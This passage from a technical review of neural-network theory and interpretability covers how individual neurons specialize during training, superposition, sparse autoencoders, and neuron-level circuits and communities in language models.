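Maennel and colleagues idealized the starting weights as shrinking to zero. In *Early Alignment in Two-Layer Networks Training is a Two-Edged Sword*, Boursier and Flammarion (2024) proved a version for small but nonzero starting weights. If the scale of these weights, λ, is below a threshold that depends on the data but not on the network's width, neurons line up with extremal vectors or become dead in a time proportional to the logarithm of 1/λ. The theorem excludes neurons that start pointing almost exactly the wrong way, special datasets such as the one above with right angles, and data for which G has saddle points.

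There are usually very few directions. Boursier and Flammarion count one or two extremal vectors in most earlier studies that follow training from beginning to end.

They also prove that alignment can stop a network from fitting its training data. In one case that satisfies their conditions, the inputs are −0.95, 0 and 0.95, and the labels are 1, 0.1 and 1. Two ReLU neurons can fit these points exactly, since max(0, x + 0.05) + max(0, 0.05 − x) gives 1, 0.1 and 1. But from small enough starting weights, every neuron that isn't dead and has a positive outgoing weight turns towards the same direction, one that is active on all three points. Together these neurons act like a single neuron and settle on the best straight line, which outputs 0.7 everywhere. The remaining errors cancel out for a neuron that is active on all three points, so the neurons stay aligned, and adding more doesn't help,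 even at infinite width.

Maennel and colleagues point out that even when the starting weights are small, some neurons may still point in other directions when the loss begins to fall. Those neurons can become important later. Engineers normally start with larger weights, and alignment alone predicts less as the starting weights become more realistic.

### Which neuron gets which cluster

*Revenge of Monosemanticity* derives how many neurons take each role. Its data come from K overlapping clusters, and in each cluster the label is a cubic function of a different input coordinate. The network trains on unlimited data, starting with tiny hidden weights and zero outgoing weights.

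According to the theorem, early in training nearly all of each neuron's weight lies in the direction towards one cluster's centre and the direction that determines that cluster's labels. The neuron's starting direction determines which cluster. Every cluster is equally likely, and each neuron's cluster is independent of the others'.

It follows that with 25 clusters and 1,000 neurons, each cluster should get about 40, give or take six. K · ln(K/η) neurons are enough to cover all K clusters with a probability of at least 1 − η, which means 196 neurons for 25 clusters and a probability of 99%. In this setting, theorists can derive the kinds of neuron and their rough numbers without following any single neuron, although only for the early part of training.

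The researchers also trained ordinary networks with 4,096 hidden neurons on 25 well-separated clusters. They called a neuron specialized if the cosine between its weights and the plane of one cluster's two directions was at least 0.9:

| Nonlinear function | Neurons that matter to the output | Share of these that specialized (%) | Share of specialized neurons with over half their activation energy from their own cluster (%) |
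|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 3,879 | 15.7 | 65.7 |
| GELU | 431 | 77.7 | 45.7 |

No neurons were specialized when the weight directions were random, so training clearly produces the specialization. But the theorem predicts that every neuron will specialize, and only about one in six did so in the ReLU network. The experiment differs from the theorem in its data, starting weights and length of training, and it doesn't show which difference matters. The percentages also make the gap between the two activation functions look larger than the counts do, which are about 610 specialized neurons for ReLU and 335 for GELU. The last column shows that a neuron's weights can point towards one cluster while the neuron still responds to others.

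### The same function, different roles

A neuron's starting direction isn't always enough to predict its role. Wang (2026) proves in *Hidden Gauge Controls Feature Specialization in ReLU Networks* that rescaling ReLU neurons, which leaves the network's function unchanged, can by itself determine which of them learns a feature.

Wang's proof uses a teacher-student setup, in which a student network learns to match the labels that a teacher network produces. Here the teacher is a single ReLU neuron and the inputs are Gaussian noise. The student's neurons all start with the same direction, at most 60 degrees from the teacher's, and contribute equally to the output. If their weights also have the same scale, the neurons stay identical and share the feature equally.

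In Wang's example with eight neurons, one neuron starts with a large outgoing weight (about 5.7) and small incoming weights (length 0.022), and the other seven have these two numbers reversed. Each still contributes 1/8 of the starting output. A neuron turns at a speed proportional to its outgoing weight divided by the length of its incoming weights, so the first neuron initially turns about 65,000 times as fast as the others. It reaches the teacher's direction and fits the labels while the others have hardly moved.

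The slower neurons don't catch up later, because they learn from the same error as the favoured neuron, which removes it. Wang proves that they can therefore turn only slightly during the rest of training. Since they still point the wrong way, the network can match the teacher only if their contributions shrink to zero, and they do. Both networks end up computing the same function, though all eight neurons contribute in one and only a single neuron does in the other.

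The scales in this construction are extreme, and the proof requires a larger imbalance when there are more neurons. But in Wang's experiments with two features and neurons that did not start as duplicates, changing the scales also changed which neuron learned which feature. Predicting a neuron's role therefore requires knowing its starting weights, not just the function it computes.

### Merging before splitting

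Researchers can see how two roles separate when the teacher has two neurons. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Descent on Two ReLU Neurons*, studied a student that also has two neurons, with all outgoing weights fixed at 1. The teacher's neurons are at most 90 degrees apart, the inputs are again Gaussian noise, and the student's weights start small.

Both student neurons first turn towards the bisector, the direction halfway between the two teacher neurons, because a single small neuron correlates best with the teacher's total output there. They then grow until they reach a saddle, a point where the gradient is zero but the loss can still fall in some directions. If the teacher neurons are at right angles, both student neurons have a length of about 0.76 at this point, and the loss has fallen from 0.659 to about 0.089. This means about 87% of the initial loss is gone before the two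 student neurons take on different roles.

At the saddle, any small difference between the neurons along the direction from one teacher to the other grows exponentially. When the teachers are at right angles, this difference grows a thousandfold in about 12 units of time, and the neurons then split, one towards each teacher. Li and colleagues prove that the neurons learn to copy the teachers perfectly from almost every starting point. The time before the split grows with the logarithm of the number of input dimensions, because in higher dimensions a smaller share of the random initial difference between the neurons lies along that direction.

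In about half of random starts, one student neuron leans slightly towards the first teacher and the other towards the second. These leanings keep their signs throughout training, so the starting weights show which neuron will copy which teacher. But the leanings can be very small, which may be one reason changing a single weight early in training can lead a network to a different solution.

### A good loss curve without neurons

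In *A "feature ODE" describing the learning behavior of shallow MLPs*, Turnbull, Ottlik and Simon (2026) predict the loss without describing neurons. They replace the hidden neurons' separate nonlinear functions with one operation on the whole layer, which multiplies its values together in every combination. For simple targets, training this substitute reduces to ordinary differential equations (ODEs), which give the rates at which a handful of numbers change. If the target is one coordinate of the input, there are only two numbers, coupled in the same way as v and w in the smallest linear network.

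The equations predict, for instance, that a network needs about 1.4 times as many training steps to learn the product of two coordinates as to learn the square of one, if the coordinates are otherwise equivalent. Experiments with real networks matched this prediction. For a target such as z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃, the predicted loss falls in three stages, and the measured loss roughly follows it.

Turnbull and colleagues call this agreement surprising because they did not derive the substitute from the real network through justified approximations. They note that the substitute has no separate neurons, so it cannot represent specialization. In a network that learned z₁ + z₁z₂, the neurons became clearly different, yet the equations still predicted the loss well. An accurate loss curve is therefore weak evidence that a theory describes what happens inside the network. On other targets, specialization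 mattered more and the predictions were less accurate.

### Waves in modular addition

Modular addition works like a clock. On a clock with 23 hours, 15 + 12 is 4, because 27 is 4 more than 23. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a network with 512 ReLU neurons on all pairs of numbers from 0 to 22. Each neuron has one incoming weight per number, shared by both inputs, and one outgoing weight per possible answer.

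After training, a neuron's 23 incoming weights trace out a wave, and so do its outgoing weights:

incoming weight for number j = α · cos(2πkj/23 + φ)

outgoing weight for answer j = β · cos(2πkj/23 + 2φ)

Each neuron has a single frequency k, a whole number from 1 to 11. The angle φ, the wave's phase, differs between neurons, but the outgoing phase is always twice the incoming one. This pattern appeared in every training run.

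Waves are useful here because multiplying them adds their angles. If the neuron squares its pre-activation, which is easier to analyse than ReLU, its contribution to answer j contains the term cos(2πk(x + y − j)/23). This is largest when j is the correct answer. A single neuron doesn't separate the answers well, since at frequency 1 the term is 1 for the correct answer and 0.96 for the answers next to it. But adding the term over all 11 frequencies gives 11 for the correct answer and −0.5 for every other answer. Other parts of each contribution depend on φ and cancel when the phases are evenly spread. Even then, the answers 2x and 2y get peaks about half as high as the correct one, which is too low to cause mistakes.

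### Which frequency a neuron gets

A neuron's random starting weights contain all 11 frequencies at once, and the frequencies then compete. He and colleagues derived equations for this competition from small starting weights. Let αₖ and βₖ be the sizes of the incoming and outgoing waves at frequency k, and let Δₖ be the gap between the outgoing phase and twice the incoming phase. With p = 23, the sizes follow

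dαₖ/dt ≈ 2p · αₖβₖ · cos Δₖ

dβₖ/dt ≈ p · αₖ² · cos Δₖ

At first, neither the frequencies nor the neurons affect one another. The waves grow fastest when Δₖ is zero, and training also moves Δₖ towards zero. A frequency whose waves start large and nearly aligned, with Δₖ near zero, therefore outgrows the others.

As in winner-take-most, training widens a small advantage that was there by chance. Suppose two frequencies are already aligned and one starts 20% larger than the other in both layers. If the incoming waves are √2 times the size of the outgoing ones, the equations have a simple solution, in which the smaller frequency has grown less than sixfold by the time the larger has grown a hundredfold. He and colleagues prove that when all frequencies start at the same size, the one with the smallest starting gap dominates with high probability.

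The seed thus decides each neuron's frequency, but in a wide network all 11 frequencies appear whatever the seed. No frequency has a built-in advantage, because multiplying every number by the same nonzero factor, modulo 23, turns one frequency into another and leaves the addition task unchanged. We should therefore expect about 47 of the 512 neurons at each frequency. With only 20 neurons, one or two frequencies would typically be missing if the neurons' frequencies were independent, and the missing ones would vary with the seed.

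A network can perform well without using every frequency. He and colleagues built networks of 128 neurons by hand, varying the number of frequencies. The average loss was 1.64 with one frequency, 0.60 with two, 0.029 with four and practically zero with eight, compared with 3.14 for guessing. Two trained networks could therefore solve the task equally well with different sets of frequencies. The kind of neuron that will form is predictable from the task, but which neurons of that kind a network learns depends on its starting weights.

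The theorems about competition assume squared pre-activations, training on every possible pair and an early stage of training. For ReLU, He and colleagues analysed the gradient of a neuron that already has a single frequency. Training also adds some strength to multiples of that frequency, but the r-th multiple gets only about 1/r² as much as the main one. When they replaced ReLU with a square in the trained network, accuracy stayed at 100%, while a cube reduced it to about chance. This supports using the square to explain the finished network, but it is less suitable for explaining training, because networks trained with squares tend to be unstable, with a few neurons growing much faster than the rest.

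The clean waves also take longer to appear if some pairs are missing from the training data. When He and colleagues trained on 75% of the pairs, the network first memorized them. By then, each neuron had a leading frequency mixed with weaker ones. The network was right on test pairs whose mirror image it had seen, such as (12, 15) after (15, 12), and wrong on all the others. Weight decay then gradually removed the weaker frequencies, and test accuracy approached 100%. This delayed generalization is called grokking. The starting weights can therefore determine a neuron's winning frequency long before the neuron becomes a clean wave.

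### Two laws about whole layers

Theorists can work from an exact description of modular addition, but they have no such description of photographs or text. For networks trained on natural data, the most precise regularities are about whole layers rather than individual neurons.

Vardan Papyan, X. Y. Han and David Donoho described one of these, neural collapse, in 2020. If training continues after a classifier has fitted all its training examples, the last hidden layer's activations for each class converge towards a single point. These points become equally far from their common centre and from each other. With ten classes, the angle between any two, measured from that centre, approaches 96.4 degrees. Theorists can derive this arrangement in simplified models that treat the last layer's activations as freely adjustable.

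Neural collapse fixes the angles between classes but not how the classes align with individual neurons. The angles could be the same whether ten neurons each respond to one class or all 512 neurons of a layer respond to mixtures of classes. Neural collapse also concerns only the last hidden layer and the labels used in training. Yang and colleagues found that activations that seem to have collapsed can still separate subclasses that are not marked in the labels.

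The neural feature ansatz applies to earlier layers as well. Simon and colleagues list it with scaling laws among the field's simple empirical laws. According to the ansatz, training makes a layer amplify the directions in its input that affect the network's output. More precisely, for a layer with weight matrix W, training makes WᵀW roughly proportional to the average gradient outer product, or to a power of it. WᵀW records how strongly the layer as a whole responds to each input direction, and the average gradient outer product records how strongly the network's output depends on each direction, averaged over the data.

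WᵀW is a sum over neurons, and different sets of neurons can give the same sum. For example, two neurons with weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) give the same WᵀW as two with weights (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6). In a ReLU layer the two pairs respond to different inputs, but the ansatz does not distinguish between them.

In the clustered data in *Revenge of Monosemanticity*, each cluster's labels depend on a different direction. An average over all the data makes these directions look equally important and loses the fact that each matters in only one cluster. The researchers compared ordinary networks with the Recursive Feature Machine, which learns from the average gradient outer product and has no neurons. The two did about equally well with one or two clusters, but the networks had lower test error with 10 or 50.

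The paper also proves that when the input reveals its cluster exactly, a network with limited weights can learn the task from a number of examples that grows as a fixed power of the number of clusters. The Recursive Feature Machine cannot do this, even if it is given the true average. The proof concerns the best-fitting network of this kind and doesn't show that gradient descent would find it. In the experiments, though, gradient descent did produce neurons that specialized in single clusters, which is information the average leaves out.

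## Is the single neuron the right unit to study?

On artificial data, theorists can sometimes predict that each neuron will specialize in one cluster, but networks trained on photographs or text may have few neurons that are so easy to describe. Critics object that random directions in a layer may be as meaningful as single neurons, that the neurons with the clearest roles may matter little to the network's performance, and that many neurons respond to several unrelated things. Each objection is partly right. Recent experiments on language models suggest that a small group of neurons is often a better unit to study than a single neuron.

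### Are random directions as meaningful as neurons?

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) searched images that a network had not trained on for those that most activated a given neuron. In a network for handwritten digits, the top images for one neuron had something in common, such as a round stroke at the bottom. The researchers then replaced the neuron with a random direction, which scores each image by a random weighted sum of the whole layer's activations. The top images still had something in common, and the same was true of AlexNet on photographs. They concluded that meaning seems to lie in the layer's whole space of activations rather than in individual neurons.

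They judged this by eye, from a short row of images for each direction, and the test is easy to pass. If a layer gives similar images similar activations, images that resemble a top-ranked image will also rank near the top for any direction, so the row will look coherent even if the direction has no meaning.

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, used a score instead. They had images with labels for about 1,200 concepts, from colours and textures to objects, and most labels covered exact areas of the image. For each neuron, they marked the 0.5% of image positions where it was most active. The neuron's score for a concept is

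score = (area both marked and labelled) / (area marked, labelled or both)

A neuron counts as a detector if its best score is above 0.04. If a concept covers 2% of the image area, about 19% of the neuron's marked area has to fall on the concept to reach that score, compared with 2% by chance.

The researchers applied this method to the 256 neurons in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognize places. When they rotated the layer at random, the number of different concepts with a detector fell by 80%. The rotation removed no information, since a later layer could undo it. We would expect this drop if ReLU makes the neuron axes special.

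The two results conflict less than they seem to. Szegedy and colleagues asked whether a direction's top images share anything, while Bau and colleagues asked whether a direction picks out a concept people have a word for. Random directions pass the first, easier test and mostly fail the second, though they still matched a fifth as many concepts as single neurons did. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), a longer version of the dissection study, reports that for most concepts, the best neuron's top images fitted the concept better than those of the best rotated direction.

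The choice of layer may explain some of the remaining disagreement. Szegedy and colleagues focused mainly on features close to the output. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) reports that neurons in the fully connected layers near the output tend to respond to a variety of concepts. The image that best activated one of them looked like a mixture of a yellow dog and a bathtub. If neurons in these layers already mix concepts, rotating them would destroy less structure. Running both tests on the same layers would show how much the choice of layer matters.

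Neurons are therefore better candidates for study than random directions, at least in convolutional layers. But the images that activate a neuron most strongly are, alone, weak evidence of what it does.

### Do networks need their most selective neurons?

A neuron can match a concept perfectly without the network depending on it. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested this for neurons that prefer one class. They measured

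selectivity = (m₁ − m₂) / (m₁ + m₂)

Here m₁ is the neuron's mean activation on the class that activates it most, and m₂ is its mean activation on all other classes. A neuron that averages 3 on sevens and 1 on other digits has a selectivity of 0.5. A neuron that is active for only one class has a selectivity of 1.

Morcos and colleagues then silenced neurons one at a time and measured how much the test loss rose. In a digit classifier, the rank correlation between a neuron's selectivity and the increase in loss was only 0.095. In a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 it was −0.428, so the more selective neurons tended to matter less. Most of that negative correlation came from the early layers, while the later layers showed no relationship. In a residual network trained on ImageNet, silencing selective neurons was no more harmful than silencing others. They suggested that highly selective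 neurons might even harm a network, and that studying them could be misleading. They noted that they had tested selectivity only for classes, not for simpler features.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that overall accuracy hides the damage to individual classes. In a network with 365 classes, losing 50 points of accuracy on one class lowers the average by only 0.14 points. When they silenced a neuron in AlexNet that responds to beds, overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. Silencing a neuron that responds to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points. For more than half of the neurons in the last convolutional layer, silencing the neuron lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points.

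Some of these drops must be due to chance, because the researchers looked for the worst of 365 classes and had only 200 test images for each. To check this, they removed random directions from the same layer, which caused smaller worst-case drops. More selective neurons tended to matter more to their worst-hit class, even though they mattered less to overall accuracy.

The link between what a neuron responds to and what its removal damages carries over to other training runs. Zhou and colleagues trained AlexNet from five seeds. They then fitted a simple classifier to neurons from three of the networks to predict, from a neuron's selectivity for each class, which class its removal would hurt most. On neurons from the other two networks, the classifier was right 38% of the time, compared with 0.3% for random guessing among the 365 classes.

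Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, removed groups of neurons from the last convolutional layer of a VGG network trained on the same 365 kinds of scene. For each class, they ranked the layer's 512 neurons by the damage that removing each one did on training images, then tested groups on other images. For ski resorts, they found:

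| Neurons left in the layer | Telling ski resorts from other scenes (%) | Naming the right class out of 365 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 81.4 | 53.3 |
| All but the 4 most important | 64.0 | Not reported |
| All but the 20 most important | 53.5 | 52.6 |
| Only the 20 most important | 77.7 | 2.1 |
| Guessing | 50 | 0.27 |

The four most important neurons respond to snow, mountains, houses and trees. Other classes showed the same pattern. On average, removing a class's top 20 neurons reduced accuracy on the two-way task to 53.0%, while removing the other 492 reduced it by only 3.6 points. A class therefore depends on a small set of neurons, and several classes can share a neuron. The bed neuron, for example, matters to both bedrooms and youth hostels.

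The importance of selective neurons can also depend on whether researchers remove neurons cumulatively. *Understanding Neural Networks and Individual Neuron Importance via Information-Ordered Cumulative Ablation* (2018) confirms that selectivity is a poor guide to a neuron's importance when neurons from all layers are pooled. But when the researchers removed more and more neurons from one layer of a ReLU network, the selective ones mattered more. Redundancy could explain the difference, since other neurons can make up for losing one neuron more easily than for losing many.

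Ablation shows what a trained network depends on, but not whether the network had to learn it. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) raises this objection to all the earlier ablation studies. Leavitt and Morcos trained networks with a loss term that discouraged selective neurons. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) summarizes the results as showing that networks do not need to learn class selectivity, and that learning it sometimes makes them worse. A similar penalty could test Carbonnelle's claim that separating clusters within a class helps a network generalize.

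Zhou and colleagues are right that many selective neurons contribute to the performance of the networks that have them, but a network without such neurons can perform the same task, as Leavitt and Morcos argue. Studying selective neurons is therefore useful for understanding how a particular network works, but they may not explain why networks in general perform well.

### Three features in two neurons

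Even a neuron that matters may have no single meaning. One neuron in a well-known image classifier responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* cites a study in which the language model GPT-4 wrote a short explanation of each of the 307,000 neurons in a GPT-2 model. Only 5,203 of the explanations, or 1.7%, accounted for more than half of the variation in the neuron's activation. Some of the failures may be due to GPT-4 rather than the neurons.

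The leading explanation is superposition, the sharing of neurons among features. Suppose two ReLU neurons have to represent three features, A, B and C. Feature A activates only neuron 1, feature B activates only neuron 2, and feature C activates both. Three neurons in the next layer can recover the features from the activations n₁ and n₂:

A = max(0, n₁ − n₂)

B = max(0, n₂ − n₁)

C = max(0, n₁ + n₂ − 1)

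| Features present | n₁ | n₂ | Recovered A | Recovered B | Recovered C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A and B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A and C | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

The next layer recovers a feature perfectly when it is the only one present, but it can't distinguish A and B together from C. This arrangement works well only if the features are rare. If each is present independently on 1% of inputs, two or more occur together on only about 0.03% of inputs. But if each is present half the time, two or more occur together on half of all inputs, and the network would do better to drop one of them.

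Without the nonlinear ReLU function, the next layer would always mistake C for A, because any weighted sum of n₁ and n₂ that gives 1 for A and 0 for B must also give 1 for C. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) argues more generally that purely linear representations could not easily handle this kind of interference, and that networks use their nonlinear functions to deal with it.

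Superposition complicates both recording and ablation of single neurons. Neuron 1 is active for two unrelated features, A and C, so its top images would be a mixture of both. Silencing it would erase A and change C to (0, 1), so the next layer would respond as if B were present. Recording both neurons together would show which pattern of activity represents each feature.

But a polysemantic neuron does not prove superposition. Two neurons can represent two features along rotated axes, so each neuron responds to both features even though there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* describes this case and two others, in which features are represented nonlinearly or the network does not represent separate features at all. In 2026 Nick Cammarata argued that much apparent polysemanticity comes from neurons that generalize across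 related patterns, so a response that looks unrelated to a neuron's usual ones may be an extension of them.

### Sparse autoencoders and their limits

If features share neurons, researchers can try to separate them again. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that they train on a layer's activations. It has far more features than the layer has dimensions, and for each input it tries to rebuild the activations from only a few of them. If x is the list of activations, the original design computes

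f = max(0, W₁(x − b₁) + b₂)

x̂ = W₂f + b₁

Each number in f says how active one feature is, and each column of W₂ is the direction in the layer that represents that feature. Together the columns form the dictionary. Training minimizes

|x − x̂|² + λ · (sum of the numbers in f)

The first term rewards an accurate copy, and the second penalizes the use of many features.

In the two-neuron example, a good dictionary would contain the directions (1, 0) for A, (0, 1) for B and (0.71, 0.71) for C, each of length 1. The autoencoder could rebuild the activations (1, 1) from A and B with a sparsity penalty of 1 + 1 = 2, or from C alone with a penalty of 1.41. It therefore selects C, which is correct if C was present and wrong if A and B happened to occur together. The method thus relies on features being rare.

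Autoencoders have produced large numbers of features that people can describe, but researchers reported two problems with them in 2025. One is that the dictionaries depend on the autoencoder's own seed. When researchers trained autoencoders with about 131,000 features on the same layer of Llama 3 8B, only about 30% of the features recurred from one seed to another. The language model and the text were the same each time, so a dictionary cannot simply be a list of the features that the model contains. (This is a different test from comparing neurons across separately trained models, where the models themselves differ.)

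The other problem is that autoencoders find interpretable-looking features even in transformers with random weights. Standard summary scores, including automatic ratings of how well a description fits a feature, were often similar for trained and untrained transformers. Text already has a lot of structure, such as particular words and phrases, and random weights may preserve much of it. A feature that is active only on one word could therefore come from the input rather than from anything the model learned. But the researchers who made this comparison also found that some features in trained models clearly come from learned computation.

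Interpretability alone therefore doesn't prove learning, even in single neurons. The natural control is to run the same analysis on an untrained network. Balogh's on/off pattern in GPT-2 Small and the Rosetta neurons that Dravid and colleagues counted both passed this test.

Autoencoders also make it harder to follow training. A neuron remains the same part of the network, so researchers can record its activation and derivative at every step. A dictionary fitted to the finished model may not suit earlier versions, and fitting a new one at every checkpoint takes a lot of computation and makes it hard to match features between checkpoints.

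### Circuits made of neurons

Researchers also use dictionaries to find circuits, the parts of a model that together produce a particular behaviour. They generally assumed that circuits made of neurons would be much larger than circuits made of autoencoder features, but Arora and colleagues found that the difference in size came largely from how earlier studies had measured neurons.

Their main test was subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. The model sees the beginning of a sentence, such as "The parents", and the researchers measure how much it prefers "are" to "is". They compare this with a matching sentence in which the subject is singular. To rank the neurons, they multiply the change in each neuron's activation between the two sentences by an estimate of how strongly that activation affects the preference. They then keep the neurons with the highest scores and test this circuit in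 two ways:

faithfulness = (preference with only the circuit intact − baseline) / (preference of the whole model − baseline)

completeness = (preference with only the circuit removed − baseline) / (preference of the whole model − baseline)

"Removed" means that the researchers fix an activation at its average over the dataset, and the baseline is the preference when they do this to every activation. Suppose the whole model scores 4 and the baseline is 0. If the circuit alone scores 3.8, its faithfulness is 0.95. If the model without the circuit scores 0.2, completeness is 0.05. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0.

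Earlier comparisons used the outputs of each layer's MLP, which are weighted sums of the neurons' activations. No nonlinear function is applied to these sums, so their axes are arbitrary. When Arora and colleagues used the hidden neurons themselves, the circuits became about 100 times smaller. Autoencoder features still had a small advantage under integrated gradients, a common way of estimating each part's effect, but it disappeared with a newer method, RelP. RelP estimates effects in a copy of the model that replaces nonlinear steps with linear approximations, though the final tests used the original model.

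With RelP, 100 to 200 of the model's nearly half a million neurons were enough for almost perfect scores. The method counts a neuron separately for each word position, so the number of different neurons may be even smaller. But the sentences came from four simple templates, and the circuits were fitted to each template, which makes the task easier than handling ordinary text. A small circuit also doesn't imply that each of its neurons has one meaning.

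Their question about the capital of the state containing Dallas gives a better idea of what the neurons do. The method selected 257 neurons, and the researchers chose 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Rescaling the activations of five groups changed the model's top answer in the expected way, but rescaling the "state" group did not. For example, suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states. These results fit the proposed roles well, although the researchers picked the neurons for their descriptions, and most of the circuit remains unexplained.

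### Groups that recur across texts

Arora and colleagues chose the tasks and then looked for the neurons. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* describes the reverse approach, also on Llama 3.1 8B. For each of ten million pieces of text, the researchers found the five neurons in each layer that most affected the model's next word. They linked neurons that appeared together more often than expected, then used an algorithm to divide the resulting graph into groups, or communities.

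They then tested each community on new texts. Removing the community had to change the model's prediction substantially, and keeping it while removing nearly all the other neurons in the same layers had to preserve the prediction. They compared predictions using the KL divergence, which is 0 if two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more.

One community contains six neurons in six layers and makes the model choose a word that begins with a vowel after "an". When the researchers removed these six, the median divergence was 4.99. When they instead kept only ten of the 86,016 neurons in those layers, it was 0.053. The ten were these six and four others that are each among the most important in their layer for more than 20% of texts.

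No single neuron in the group is necessary. On texts where the group passed the tests, the researchers kept only the community and the same four other neurons, then removed members of the community:

| Neurons removed from the group | Mean KL divergence |
|---|---|
| None | 0.06 |
| Any one | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| The strongest and one other | 0.65 |
| The same two and a third | 2.20 |
| All six | 4.56 |

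The strongest of the six neurons could perform much of the group's function alone, with a divergence of 0.68 when the other five were removed. Yet removing only that neuron had almost no effect, because the others compensated. Someone who removed neurons one at a time would wrongly conclude that none of the six mattered. Redundancy varies between communities, however. In one that copies names from earlier in the text, removing a single neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

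The communities explain only a minority of predictions. For 10.3% of new texts, a community of at most 128 neurons passed the tests in at least one layer, and for 3.3%, one passed in at least 12 layers. About 3% of texts pass the one-layer test by chance, the rate the researchers found after shuffling neurons between communities. The method examines only the last position in the text, so it can miss communities whose neurons work at several positions. Predictions for the remaining texts might depend on other small groups that the method missed, or on many neurons at once.

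The study also recovered many of the 28 neurons that Feucht and colleagues had earlier found in one layer of the same model. These neurons carry out addition in base 10, and the model uses them for plain sums and for questions about hours, weekdays and months. They fall into groups with different periods, much like the waves that He and colleagues derived for modular addition. A large language model thus contains groups of neurons similar to those that theorists can explain in a small network.

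### Activation and contribution

Activation alone was a poor way to find communities. In a smaller comparison, ranking neurons only by how active they were produced communities that covered 2.7% of texts, slightly fewer than the shuffled ones did. Ranking neurons by activation times effect on the output raised this to 9.9%.

*Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (Melander, Alaoui and colleagues, 2026) builds a method for image classifiers on the same distinction. It defines a neuron's contribution as its share of the network's output on a given image. As a rough illustration, a neuron with an activation of 0.5 and an effect of 4 per unit adds 2 to the output, while a more active neuron, with an activation of 5 and an effect of −0.2 per unit, has a smaller effect overall and lowers the output by 1.

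The researchers computed the contributions of channels (the neurons of a convolutional layer) in a residual network on 50,000 ImageNet photographs. In every layer they examined, fewer channels had large contributions than had large activations. They then trained a sparse autoencoder on the contributions to find channels that often act together. Although the autoencoder had no access to the class labels, its groups corresponded to classes more closely than single channels or groups based on activations did. In one example, removing 2% of a layer's channels greatly reduced the network's ability to recognize black widow spiders and left other classes largely unaffected.

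This is good evidence for studying groups by what they do to the output. But the groups come from an autoencoder, so they may vary with its random seed. Melander and colleagues report that the seed hardly changed how accurately the autoencoder rebuilt the contributions, but two equally accurate autoencoders can still produce different groups.

Experiments that track neurons during training could also measure each neuron's contribution to the loss. Carbonnelle and De Vleeschouwer recorded pre-activations and the derivative ∂L/∂a. Multiplying this derivative by the activation gives a rough estimate of the contribution, so similar recordings could show when a neuron starts to contribute as well as when it becomes selective.

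### Does one task always use the same neurons?

A circuit is a poor description of a task if the model uses different neurons for each example. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) tested whether this happens in five language models on six tasks, including addition, logic and school science questions. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they took the 10% of neurons with the largest estimated effects as the circuit. They then measured what share of each circuit's neurons appeared in the circuits of at least half the examples. They did the same for larger components (attention heads and whole MLPs).

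They also asked whether a circuit is specific to its task. To measure this, they removed the neurons or components that a task's examples shared and compared the loss of accuracy with the loss from removing another task's set. These are the results for their two ways of estimating effects:

| | Components | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Median share of an example's circuit that is common to the task (%) | 88.6 and 78.4 | 3.9 and 4.5 |
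| Extra accuracy lost when removing the task's own set (points) | 0.7 and 5.4 | 29.4 and 26.8 |

The same components recur from example to example, mostly because the model uses them whatever the task. The neurons shared across a task's examples are much more specific to that task, but they make up only a small part of each example's circuit.

The 3.9% is less damaging to neuron-level research than it looks. These models have between about 229,000 and 350,000 neurons, so a list of 10% of them has at least 22,900, and 3.9% of that is about 900. Arora and colleagues needed no more than about 200 to control subject-verb agreement. If only a few hundred neurons reliably matter to a task, a list of 22,900 will consist mostly of neurons with small effects, which we should expect to vary. Li and Subramani also tried shorter lists, down to 1% of the neurons, but reuse was still far below that of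 components. Some variation is probably real, since two science questions can require different knowledge.

More seriously, the two methods often chose different neurons. For the same task, only 16% of the neurons chosen by at least one method were chosen by both. A claim that a particular neuron belongs to a circuit therefore needs a direct test, such as removing that neuron together with different sets of other neurons.

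Autoencoder features didn't solve the problem in Gemma 2 2B, the only model where Li and Subramani tried them. Feature circuits were about as specific as neuron circuits and only slightly more consistent. Li and Subramani also followed OLMo-2-1B through training. The share of a circuit that recurred across examples peaked within the first 32 billion tokens and then declined, so a group of neurons identified early in training may describe the finished model less well.
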